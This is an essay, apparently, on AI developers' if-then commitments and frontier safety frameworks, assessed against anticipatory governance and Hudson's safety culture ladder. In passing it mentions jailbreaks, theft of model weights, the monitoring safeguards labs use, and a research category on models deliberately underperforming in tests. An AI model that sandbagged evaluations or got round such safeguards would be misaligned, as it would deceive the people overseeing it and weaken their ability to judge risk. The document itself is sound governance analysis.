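# If-then commitments in AI safety: anticipatory governance or calculative rule-following?

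## What an if-then commitment is and what the safety culture ladder measures

An if-then commitment is an AI developer's promise that if a future model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer will hold it back until specified protections are in place. Defenders call this forward-looking because the developer decides what to do before the danger exists. Critics can reply that a fixed list of triggers and procedures is typical of the "calculative" stage of safety culture, in which an organisation measures and complies but does not look for the unexpected.

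Defenders of if-then commitments judge them by the standard of anticipatory governance, which means building the capacity to manage a technology while people can still shape it, without claiming to predict its future. Critics judge them by the safety culture ladder, a five-stage scale that Patrick Hudson, a safety researcher at Leiden University, developed with the oil and gas industry in mind.

### The parts of a commitment, with an example

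Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, broke it down into its parts in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. As he puts it, if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. The name "if-then commitment" comes from another paper, as he acknowledges, and companies use their own names for such promises, but the same parts recur: a trigger, a test for it, an early-warning level, safeguards, a promise of delay, and sometimes an escape clause.

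His example is a model that can advise a novice on building a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. Few people could make one today. One estimate, given in testimony to the US Congress, was that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus with a published genome. A model that could do the job of an expert adviser, answering questions and looking at photographs of the work in progress, would give that help to anyone with access to it.

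That capability is the trigger, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire and many company documents call a capability threshold. He defines it roughly, by imagining a user with a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The model has reached the trigger if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer could pick other figures, but without any, two people could disagree about whether the same model had met the "if" condition.

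Karnofsky's primer left open what counts as catastrophic. Three months later, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looked for threats with a real chance of costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of costing it more than $10 billion. He also argued there that a trigger is only worth writing when the protection is expensive or slow to build. If the protection is cheap, the developer can adopt it as soon as the risk looks at all plausible.

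No one can directly test whether a model has reached this trigger, because the ideal experiment would mean giving a group of novices the model and some basic equipment, telling them to make and release the weapon, and comparing them with a group who had no model. Testers use substitutes instead. They can set people laboratory tasks that are about as hard as the real steps but involve a harmless organism. They can have a human expert stand in for the model over a chat channel, to learn where novices get stuck. Or they can ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which is quick and cheap and was the most common method in 2024.

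A poor score on an easy test is decent evidence that a model is far from the trigger, but a good score is much weaker evidence that the model has reached it, because answering questions falls well short of guiding an amateur to a weapon. For models that do well on easy tests, Karnofsky proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice, such as having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous capability, but the developer would have no practical way left to check and should arguably act as though the model had it. Individual tests can also mislead in either direction, because testers may prompt a model badly and miss what it can do, or credit it with a skill when it has only memorised the answers.

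Because testing takes time and models improve in jumps, a developer can set an early-warning level below the trigger and act when a model reaches that level. For example, in its first policy, Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, committed to testing at every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly, the scale of training, with an allowance for better methods). It aimed to set its test level sixfold below the capability it feared, so that a model just under that level at one check could grow fourfold before the next and still be short of the dangerous capability.

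In practice, the sixfold margin was a target, and for at least part of the policy's first year nobody had measured whether Anthropic was meeting it. In October 2024 the company reported that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the margin. Its techniques could not predict such margins with any confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the risk to be minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but conceded that it might need proper quantitative predictions later.

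The "then" in Karnofsky's example restricts both deployment and storage. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that would reliably prevent even a determined user from getting the advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Secure storage isn't enough alone, because ordinary users might still "jailbreak" the model, meaning that they find patterns of dialogue that get it to break its rules. It is still necessary even if the model refuses every bad request, because a thief who took the weights could train the refusals away.

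Anthropic's name for its safeguards against this kind of risk is ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3, after the biosafety levels that the US government sets for laboratories. The plans that it published in October 2024 had four layers on the deployment side:

- controls on who gets which kind of access;
- classifiers, which are models that screen requests and answers as they pass;
- slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards;
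- a procedure for spotting new jailbreaks and patching them.

On the security side, the plans included a rule that several people must authorise access to the weights, and decoy weights to catch intruders.

Under Karnofsky's rule, a developer that does not have the required safeguards in time should not deploy the model or even store it, which in practice probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, uses almost the same weapons example, but there the delay depends on which safeguard is missing. A developer that cannot prevent misuse must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. A developer that cannot prevent theft must secure the weights as well as it can and build no more models with that capability until its security is good enough. So "delay" can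 mean a late product launch or a halt to research, which differ a good deal in how much the developer gives up.

The escape clause lets a careful developer continue if stopping would only hand the lead to a careless one. In Karnofsky's short version, the company may drop its commitments if someone who does not keep them is close to building more capable models. METR had suggested a clause that is harder to invoke, and Karnofsky refers readers to it for detail. Under METR's wording, the developer must believe that other companies' continued work poses an unacceptable risk, and must have tried everything else, including an intensive push for regulation. It must then tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it is using the clause and that its own work is no longer safe. The short version would let a company use the clause without telling them.

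### Where the idea came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, published its proposal on 26 September 2023. It credited the AI researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content and design, and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. METR wrote that a good policy should cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Most of these correspond to the parts above, but the bare formula "if X, then Y" leaves out accountability, which requires that someone outside the company be able to see whether it ran the tests and kept the promise. METR meant voluntary promises as a first step that worried companies could take by themselves and as practice for regulation, and did not expect them to contain the risk.

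The first such policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), had taken effect a week earlier, on 19 September 2023. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote in response to the British government's interest in the idea, says that perhaps the policy's most notable feature is its commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever the company's safety procedures fall behind. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which graded models from "low" to "critical" in each area of risk. OpenAI said it would deploy only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those at "high" or below.

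By the middle of 2024, Google DeepMind had also published a Frontier Safety Framework, which was vaguer than the earlier commitments about what the company would do when a model reached a threshold. The framework listed capability levels of concern and described a range of safeguards, but the company would decide case by case which safeguards to apply at each level.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the number of companies making such pledges rose to sixteen, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish frameworks in time for a further summit in France in 2025. The UK government, which had secured the agreement together with South Korea, announced that the companies had also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks.

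Four more companies signed later, but signing did not always lead to a published framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published frameworks as of December 2025. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. These documents are generally called "frontier safety frameworks", but not all of them are if-then commitments, since a quarter lack a threshold that could trigger the "then". The most common threats in the frameworks are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

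Public rules have since adopted the if-then form. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, which keeps a company from running out of triggers as its models improve.

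By late 2026 the two oldest frameworks were both under revision. A complete rewrite of Anthropic's RSP had taken effect in February. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had concluded that its own framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic held back a new model while it worked on stronger safeguards.

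### The safety culture ladder

The critics' standard concerns how organisations behave, whatever they write in their documents. In *Safety Culture*, a paper for a workshop in Siena in December 1999, Hudson described an organisation's culture as, roughly, who its members are, what they find important and "how we go about doing things round here". He separated values from beliefs and from working practices because they can differ. Managers may sincerely rank safety first while most people in the company still believe that accidents are caused by somebody's stupidity, and he thought that in a crisis people are likely to act on their beliefs rather than their values.

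He built on the work of the sociologist Ron Westrum, who had sorted organisations into three types by how they treat information, especially unwelcome information. A pathological organisation hides it and "shoots" the messenger. A bureaucratic organisation tolerates the messenger but may ignore the message. A generative organisation looks for information and trains people to report it.

Hudson had come to safety work after the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, in which 167 men died. In studies of the oil and gas industry he and his colleagues added two stages to Westrum's three, and he generally called the middle one "calculative" where Westrum had said "bureaucratic". With some help from Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, a magazine's account of his work, the five stages come out like this:

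- Pathological: managers care more about not getting caught than about safety, and blame accidents on careless workers.
- Reactive: safety becomes a priority after an accident, sometimes only for a while.
- Calculative: the organisation runs safety through data, procedures and management systems, but these are not yet part of how people think.
- Proactive: people use those systems to find problems before they cause accidents, and managers go out and ask the workforce what is wrong.
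- Generative: safety is part of all the work at every level, and a long spell without accidents makes people uneasy.

An organisation has to climb these steps in order. Hudson thought it impossible to get from the reactive stage to the proactive one without passing through the calculative stage, because a proactive organisation still has the systems typical of a calculative one. A company with triggers, tests and written procedures is therefore not necessarily at the calculative stage, since a company higher up would have many of them too. One would also need to know how its people use these systems and what they do about things the systems leave out.

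To place a company on the ladder, Hudson used a table of short descriptions that he developed with Westrum, covering communication, attitudes, the standing of the safety department, and the behaviour of managers and workers. He reported that the table distinguished the stages reliably, but he was speaking of oil and gas, and the entries refer to that industry's practices, such as toolbox meetings, prizes for good housekeeping, and managers walking about the site. The industry also had a long record of fires, explosions and near misses to learn from, while the catastrophes that AI developers write triggers for have not happened. Some of the descriptions carry over easily, such as the one about staff who are absorbed in safety statistics and never question their targets. Others would need rewriting before anyone could use them on an AI laboratory, so calling a developer "calculative" is, for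 now, an argument by analogy.

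## The case that committing in advance is forward-looking

The main defence of if-then commitments is that dangerous capabilities may appear quickly, while the protections against them take a long time to build. A developer that waits for harm before building protections will be too late, so it should decide in advance which protections each capability would require. Defenders can add that a company is likely to decide better before money is at stake than in the week of a launch.

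Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer makes the argument without that last point. He grants that preparing for models that do not exist yet is inherently difficult, but thinks it may be necessary if capabilities could emerge rapidly while key protections develop slowly. The argument depends on both conditions, because there would be little trouble if the protection took only a week to install or if the capability could be foreseen ten years ahead.

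### Fast capabilities and slow protections

Karnofsky (2024) made the case for speed in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He wrote that AI systems were approaching human experts on many fronts at once, and conjectured that the weapons risk could follow quickly once a model matched the best chemists and biologists. He acknowledged that there were no such systems to study, no incidents, and no statistics from which to estimate how often incidents would happen.

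The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to this kind of reasoning long before AI companies adopted it. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised ethicists of nanotechnology for sentences such as "if machines can one day connect directly to brains, our privacy is under threat". He argued that such sentences turn something barely possible into a pressing problem, and that people then neglect technologies that are already changing things. He called ethical concern "a scarce resource", a line the blog post *Against nanoethics* highlights.

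An if-then commitment is fairly well protected against this mistake because the "then" takes effect only after someone has tested an actual model. If the capability never arrives, the company loses what it spent on tests and preparation, and a company that takes lead time seriously has to spend on preparation early. The Carnegie Endowment primer argues that many different threats call for the same protections, so the work would probably be useful even against risks that nobody has thought of. This argument is convincing for the security of model weights, but less so for a filter that screens questions about one class of pathogen.

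The claim that protections take a long time to put in place has better support. When Karnofsky wrote, nobody knew how to make a model reliably refuse harmful requests without making it refuse nearly everything, and he saw no guarantee of a solution by any given date. A developer can try to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data, but only before the training run, and if it misses something it must pay for another run. Security requires many practices at once, and a weakness in one can undo the rest. Anthropic reported that several of its teams, including security and red teaming (staff who attack a system to find its faults), had to hire many more people to have a reasonable chance of putting ASL-3 in place in time.

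Taken alone, the time it takes to build protections is a reason to start now rather than wait for tests to show that a model has reached the trigger. Defenders reply that protections are expensive and that a condition limits them to the models that need them. This is a good reason to wait before applying protections, since nobody gains from locking down a harmless model, but a weaker reason to wait before developing them, because that work has to begin well before any model reaches the trigger. The early-warning level therefore has to be far enough below the trigger to leave time to build them.

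### When waiting for harm is too late

Older industries mostly manage risk with evidence that AI developers do not have. American nuclear regulators quantify a limited set of risks, those that could damage the reactor core and release radioactivity, and drug regulators require studies of a drug's effects on health indicators chosen beforehand. So one could object that a company that writes rules before such evidence exists will probably write bad ones. Karnofsky partly agrees. He says premature regulation, and even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be ill-conceived and get in the way of progress.

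He replies that there may be no solid answers until models exist that clearly pose the risk, and that mature risk management could take decades. In the meantime, he thinks companies should treat their commitments like their products, releasing a rough version, finding its faults and revising it. He describes existing commitments as a sort of minimum viable product. He suggests that critics should worry less about lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

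Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and through that marriage has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI. His proposed standard is also rather easy on companies, because a company that rewrites its framework every few months would do well on frequency even if each version were weaker than the last. Still, critics who want commitments to be rigorous immediately have to explain where the evidence would come from, and he is probably right that the realistic alternative in 2024 was no commitments.

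In the Carnegie Endowment primer, he limits if-then commitments to dangers that people can feasibly prevent, especially those that would come as a few distinct catastrophes. Where harm builds up through many smaller incidents, he thinks noticing and reacting may work better. In his weapons example, he acknowledges that strict controls on DNA synthesis and precursor materials might also stop a novice who had expert advice, but he thinks it prudent to prepare for the world as it is, where such controls may be inadequate. The premise that waiting would be too late is most secure where a mistake is irreversible, as with stolen weights, which no later policy can recover once someone has copied them.

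### What a commitment does before any model reaches the trigger

The Carnegie Endowment primer gives reasons to make the commitment even if the dangerous capability is ten years off or never comes. One reason is that people who disagree about timelines can accept the same text. Those who think the capability is imminent will expect the commitment to bring important protections soon, while those who think it distant or impossible will expect little more than some testing. Karnofsky hoped that if-then commitments would also help in the dispute over open models, whose weights anyone can download. People could discuss which capabilities should rule out open release and how to test for them, instead of arguing over whether openness is good or bad.

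The compromise does not suit everybody. As he concedes, tests can probably never rule out a dangerous capability completely, so people who think the risks are huge and imminent may find no trigger cautious enough. Others doubt that anyone can usefully weigh costs and benefits in advance. The agreement is also fragile because each side signs it expecting to be right. When a model scores close to the trigger, the two sides are likely to resume their disagreement about timelines by arguing over how to interpret the score, and by then a product will be waiting for release.

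Test designers can also use a trigger to decide what to measure. Karnofsky's weapons example specifies a user, a budget and odds that they can try to approximate in a test, whereas "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to build a test around.

The commitment can also give the company a schedule. If the company expects models to have the capability by a certain year, it can work backwards to the date by which it must staff its safety and security teams. OpenAI's first framework discussed this kind of planning. Karnofsky also hoped for a "race to the top", in which developers would compete on protections because nobody could deploy a powerful model without them. That would require every serious competitor to face the same rule, which voluntary promises cannot ensure. The tests and the schedule are more dependable benefits, since a company gets them even if it later weakens the promise.

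### Deciding now and acting later

The lead-time argument is a version of what Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the dilemma of control. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, and by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow (quoted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a young technology is still changing and that its effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life, which also makes it hard to alter.

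In 2023 a developer could easily promise to hold back some future model, because that model had no customers or revenue yet, but the developer did not know whether it would be dangerous. Once the model exists and has been tested, the developer knows much more, but it has investors and rivals to think about. An if-then commitment lets the developer decide early, when it has little to lose by promising restraint, and act later, when there is evidence. The developer only has to know in advance what would count as danger, not whether the danger is real. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that Collingridge's problem is not a true dilemma and that one can do justice to both sides of it. A conditional promise looks like one way to try.

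An if-then commitment solves the problem of knowledge better than the problem of control. The developer learns more by waiting, but commercial pressure grows in the meantime, so the commitment works only if the early decision still holds when its condition is met.

Collingridge favoured choices that people could easily correct if they turned out to be wrong, rather than relying on better prediction. By that standard, a gradual release that the developer can withdraw is a better choice than publishing the weights. The standard also supports Karnofsky's rough drafts and frequent revisions. But a promise that a company can easily revise does little to restrain it, so a developer cannot fully follow Collingridge and also bind itself.

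The best-known case for binding oneself comes from Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, who took his example from Homer in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens sing but knows that the song will make him steer towards them and die. He has his crew tie him to the mast and block their own ears with wax, so that they will neither hear the song nor obey him. This is called precommitment. Ulysses restricts his later choices because he trusts his judgement now more than he trusts the judgement he will have during the song. Defenders of if-then commitments think that the money a finished model could earn can distort a developer's judgement in the same way.

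The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that binding oneself also changes what other people do. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who knows this may decide not to attack. Similarly, a developer that has firmly bound itself to wait for safeguards gives its rivals less reason to rush. This works only if the rivals can see the commitment and believe that the developer cannot easily get out of it. An escape clause fits poorly with the example of Ulysses, who should not be able to get himself released from the mast, but it makes more sense between rivals, where it lets a developer promise to hold back as long as the others do.

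The analogy is imperfect because Ulysses knew from Circe exactly what he was facing, whereas AI developers write their triggers years ahead, with much less information than they will have at launch. A decision made in ignorance can be worse than one made under temptation. Defenders can answer that a company can fix the level of protection it will insist on early and choose the technical means later, when it knows more. That helps, but the more the company leaves open, the more it will decide under the pressure that the commitment was meant to avoid.

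Developers still have commercial motives when they write their frameworks. Karnofsky chose an invented example for the Carnegie Endowment primer partly because commercial and legal objectives could affect how a company words its own policy. So the premise should be only that developers usually have less money at stake in a hypothetical model than in a finished one.

The larger difficulty is that nobody outside a company can hold it to a voluntary policy, which it can change by publishing a new version. Karnofsky, who later came to doubt binding promises, already wrote in 2024 that one should not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He wanted outside auditors and eventually regulation. Early decisions may well be better, but without these outside checks there is little assurance that a company will follow them.

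### The frameworks against the scholarly standard

Deciding early is only part of what scholars mean by anticipatory governance. They developed the idea largely for nanotechnology, at an Arizona State University centre that the US National Science Foundation funded with $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010. Barben, Fisher, Selin and Guston (2008), in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology*, described it as the ability to "collectively imagine, critique, and thereby shape the issues" that new technologies raise. Selin (2014), in *Negotiating Plausibility*, repeats this definition. The political scientist David Guston (2014), in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, stresses how widely the ability should spread, calling it a "broad-based capacity extended through society". Anticipatory governance has three components: foresight, public engagement, and the integration of social and technical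 work.

Foresight here means working out several plausible futures for people to argue about. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) describes how the Arizona centre wrote short scenes of life with nanotechnology, had researchers check them for technical mistakes, and handed them out for discussion. The centre also held workshops with scientists. One workshop, on a device that would find signs of disease in blood, urine or saliva before symptoms appeared, led the scientists to change the focus of their research.

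Frontier safety frameworks do some of this. They describe in detail how someone might misuse a model that does not yet exist, and they draw practical conclusions. But they cover only a handful of futures, all of them catastrophes, and usually do so to set a threshold. Guston wanted to look beyond risk and also ask which futures people want. A framework built from triggers leaves that question out, since it treats any model that stays below every trigger as acceptable.

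The frameworks do badly on engagement. In 2008 the centre ran a National Citizens' Technology Forum, where lay people at six sites across the United States deliberated about nanotechnology and human enhancement. Guston concluded that they could reach discerning judgements about an emerging technology, though he acknowledged concerns about the online sessions and how much the process demanded of participants. The nearest equivalent in the Seoul pledge is a line saying that companies should define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". The Carnegie Endowment primer gives most of the work of writing triggers to companies, government safety institutes and specialists, and says everybody else can help by asking questions.

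Defenders could say that the public knows little about pathogens and that some details would help an attacker. These are good reasons not to have citizens design the tests, but they do not justify letting a company and its chosen advisers decide how likely a catastrophe may become before protections are compulsory. Any such threshold, including Karnofsky's 10%, is a judgement about the risks other people should bear, and expertise in biology does not settle it.

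Integration goes back to *Real-time technology assessment* (Guston and Sarewitz, 2002), which proposed that social scientists and policy researchers work with scientists and engineers from the outset. In the centre's main project of this kind, ten doctoral students carried out twenty studies in laboratories in North America, Europe and East Asia, collaborating with the scientists they observed. According to Guston, the scientists became more reflective about their work and changed some of their laboratory practices.

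This is where the frameworks come closest to the standard. The people who test a model and decide on its safeguards work in the same company as the people who train it, and Guston regards the laboratory as an important place for governance. But social science is missing, and the teams that Anthropic singled out for hiring do mostly technical work. Katzman and colleagues (2025), in a workshop paper for AI practitioners, argue that developers often overlook the planning stage, which sets the terms for any attempt to anticipate harm. In a frontier safety framework, this is when someone decides which harms deserve a trigger and whom to consult, and social scientists could contribute to those decisions.

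For Guston, the three components depend on each other. Citizens need scenarios to discuss, and engineers need to hear what the citizens value, so on his view a company that leaves out the public also does foresight and integration worse. The commitments would look better against the OECD's later version of anticipatory governance. *Discovery as public infrastructure* summarises that version as including agile regulation and international cooperation alongside guiding values, strategic intelligence and stakeholder engagement.

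Defenders can also reply that the scholars' programme had little power. Guston (2012), in *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?*, says that research on ethics and society received less than one per cent of the billions that the US government invested in nanotechnology. A company that follows its framework can hold back a product, which a citizens' forum cannot do. The frameworks therefore provide the authority to act in time, but they leave it with the companies, which falls far short of a capacity "extended through society".

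### Whether a trigger needs a prediction

Guston insists that anticipating is different from predicting. He traces "anticipate" to Latin roots meaning to take into possession beforehand, and connects it with "capacity". In *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?* he defends the distinction using the history of the atomic bomb. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in 1962 that nobody can steer science because nobody can predict it. As evidence he recalled a BBC programme in January 1945, a few months before the first atomic explosion, on which neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for relativity. But by then the chemist Frederick Soddy had been speaking publicly about atomic energy for decades. By 1915 he had foreseen nuclear war and was appalled by it, although he did not know what mechanism would release the energy.

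Guston concludes that people can act on a plausible picture well before it is complete. After finding enough orange and black pieces, someone doing a jigsaw may not know whether they show a pumpkin or a tiger, but can already ask what to do if it is a tiger.

A company can write a trigger without forecasting whether or when a model will reach it. Nerlich (2014), in *Anticipation and prediction*, points out that climate scientists distinguish predictions from projections, which describe what to expect if some condition holds. An if-then commitment rests on projections that people could use a model with a given capability to cause a particular harm, and that specific safeguards would stop them. These projections can be wrong, and a test of the model's abilities checks only whether it has the capability. Scheduling the work on safeguards, however, does require a forecast of when a model will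 reach the trigger.

Guston's story also shows that foreseeing the atomic bomb did not stop anyone from building it. Soddy never persuaded the public or most of his colleagues. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, wanted to keep it secret because he had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic war. Six years later he approached Einstein about the letter informing President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. If-then commitments improve on foresight alone because they specify an action before the danger is fully understood.

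In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann doubts that we need even plausible pictures of the future. He observes that firefighters train for an aeroplane hitting a nuclear plant, and pilots for engine failure in a thunderstorm, without any theory of what the future will be like. They know that such things can happen in the world as it is, and they practise responding. Capability tests partly answer his objection, because they examine a model that already exists. His warning about attention is harder to answer. He writes that policymakers and technology assessors were so sure the latest science would determine the future energy mix that they did not see fracking, an old idea, coming. Developers who draw up a careful list of triggers are also deciding where to look, and they could miss something in the same way.

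## The case that listed triggers are calculative rule-following

Nordmann's warning about misplaced attention resembles a criticism based on Hudson's safety culture ladder. Frontier safety frameworks consist largely of measurements and procedures, which are typical of the ladder's calculative stage, so the companies behind them may not have moved beyond that stage.

Nobody seems to have published an answer. The closest is a footnote in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) for independent audits of AI companies. They outline the ladder and advise auditors to check whether a company has a culture of looking for hidden faults before they cause an incident, as well as whether it has safety policies, but they don't place any company on the ladder. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks developers, with Anthropic first,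 but it uses letter grades instead of the ladder. So no group of critics is on record as calling listed triggers calculative. The argument comes from applying Hudson's criteria to the frameworks, and its strength depends on how well the criteria fit them.

### Hudson's marks of the calculative stage

Hudson chose the word "calculative" in his 1999 paper because an organisation at this stage uses quantitative risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis to justify safety measures and judge how well they work. He also describes it as "blindly following all the logically necessary steps", and as reactive, because it relies on past experience to decide how to behave. This approach can produce an impressive safety record, but safety is still an add-on to the organisation's real work, and its "safety culture" is mostly a formal structure.

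His table of descriptions for oil and gas companies gives finer marks:

- Managers have plenty of graphs and statistics but do little with them, and action comes some time after knowledge.
- The company prefers standard procedures off the shelf. It has a great many of them and seldom checks whether people know or use them.
- People concentrate on details and play with the numbers, and nobody challenges the targets.
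- They believe the company is doing well despite signs to the contrary, and cannot admit that a solution may not work the first time.
- Managers care about safety but do not always know what is going on.

How people treat targets is a better sign of whether an organisation is calculative or proactive than whether they like statistics. Hudson describes supervisors at the proactive stage as obsessed with statistics too, but people at that stage complain about targets that outsiders set for them.

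### How closely the frameworks fit

Listed triggers most closely resemble calculative rule-following in the way companies turn a test result into a decision. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one set of triggers for severe harm and a lower set for significant harm. If a model reaches none of them, the company deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers. A model at "High" needs safeguards before release, and a model at "Critical" needs them during development as well. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

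Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar approval chain for its Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Staff experts draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) approve it and inform the board. People could carry out all these steps without thinking very hard about the model, but nobody can tell from the written procedure whether they do so "blindly", as Hudson puts it.

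Off-the-shelf procedures are also fairly easy to find. Hudson remarks that calculative organisations look much alike whatever their task, while each generative organisation is shaped to suit its work. METR found many common elements in the twelve published frameworks, and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing risks. These similarities are weak evidence of calculative rule-following, though, because copying is often sensible. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, but a company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so by this measure the companies should copy each other more.

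Hudson's complaint about many procedures and few checks on their use applies to most of the companies. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for reporting test results, although xAI's framework committed it to sharing such results.

Anthropic is harder to judge on this criterion. Its current policy is newer than the one in that study and has an outside party review compliance about once a year. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and the board hears about these reports every quarter. These are real checks on use, but the yearly review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had produced and approved every Risk Report on time without asking whether the reports were right.

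Other outside reviewers do assess the reasoning in the reports, but the policy requires their review in only two cases. One is when a report covers a model that has reached the trigger for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, asks for one.

The match on quantitative risk assessment is weaker than one might expect. A calculative oil company estimates how likely an accident is and how bad it would be, whereas AI developers mostly measure what a model can do. According to Stelling and colleagues, none of the twelve developers publishes probability or severity scores for the dangers it has identified, and all score below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept. The numbers in the frameworks usually concern capability. For example, Anthropic's trigger for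 automated AI research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause.

Anthropic also promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, which is a qualitative cost-benefit analysis. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes frontier safety practices as often out of line with established risk management. In this respect, calling the companies' approach "calculative" credits them with calculations they have not done. They may not be able to do them yet, as Karnofsky argued, because there are so few incidents to calculate from.

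xAI does fit Hudson's description of statistics without follow-up. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that the company's framework included quantitative thresholds but didn't specify how crossing one would lead to safeguards. Google DeepMind has a more ambiguous rule. When a model reaches an early-warning level but the company judges that it is still far from the trigger and that its risk is acceptable, the response may include moving the early-warning level. This could be honest recalibration, because a level that every new model reaches no longer works as a warning, but to an outsider it would look much the same as playing with the numbers.

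Unchallenged targets are the mark of calculative rule-following that fits listed triggers least well, at least at Anthropic. In October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because they might miss emerging risks. It revised its trigger for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the idea behind it "has proven difficult to operationalize". It now considers fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", and prefers to ask what sort of argument a developer should make to show that the risk is low. These statements suggest that Anthropic can admit its solutions might fail the first time.

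A company can also revise a target because it is about to miss it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell these changes from legitimate adaptation.

### What the later stages add

A company at the later stages keeps the systems of a calculative one but reacts differently to good news. When nothing has gone wrong for a long time, its staff expect the next event to be one they have not met before, rather than concluding that they are safe. Hudson calls this attitude "chronic unease". He pairs this pessimism with confidence that people can cope with whatever happens, and he does not think it should put an organisation off dangerous work. In an AI company, staff with chronic unease would respond to a run of reassuring test results by asking what the tests had missed.

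Unease should lead people to look for problems before any incident. In Hudson's true safety culture, people do this in addition to using risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and accident analysis, as a calculative organisation might. CAUL OER Collective's *Moving up the Culture Ladder*, a transcript from an open textbook, explains that the unexpected becomes a greater challenge at the proactive stage because performance has improved. Once a company has dealt with the familiar accidents, unfamiliar ones make up a larger share of those that remain.

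A search of this kind requires what Westrum called "requisite imagination", the ability to picture what might go wrong. The phrase comes from the title of a 1991 chapter, *Cultures with Requisite Imagination*, which Hudson cites. Statistics cannot replace this ability, because people can count only the kinds of event that somebody thought to count. Decision-makers also need to hear about the harms that others imagine. A tester who pictures a new way for a model to cause harm will achieve little if those approving the model have time to discuss only its scores.

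Stelling and colleagues checked the twelve frameworks for any commitment to discovering kinds of risk that the company had not already identified, for example through open-ended red teaming, which has no fixed list of things to find. Every framework scored between zero and 10% on this, and eight also scored 10% or less on risk culture.

Those scores may make the companies look less curious than they are. The study covered only the frameworks, so it left out practices such as the open-ended red teaming that Anthropic described in 2022 and may or may not have continued. OpenAI keeps a second list of "research categories" for capabilities that are not ready for a full trigger, such as deliberately underperforming in tests. In a version of its framework newer than the study, Google DeepMind says that it continues to assess whether severe risks might arise in other areas. It gives no method or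 timetable for this, whereas its procedure for testing models against the listed triggers runs to several pages.

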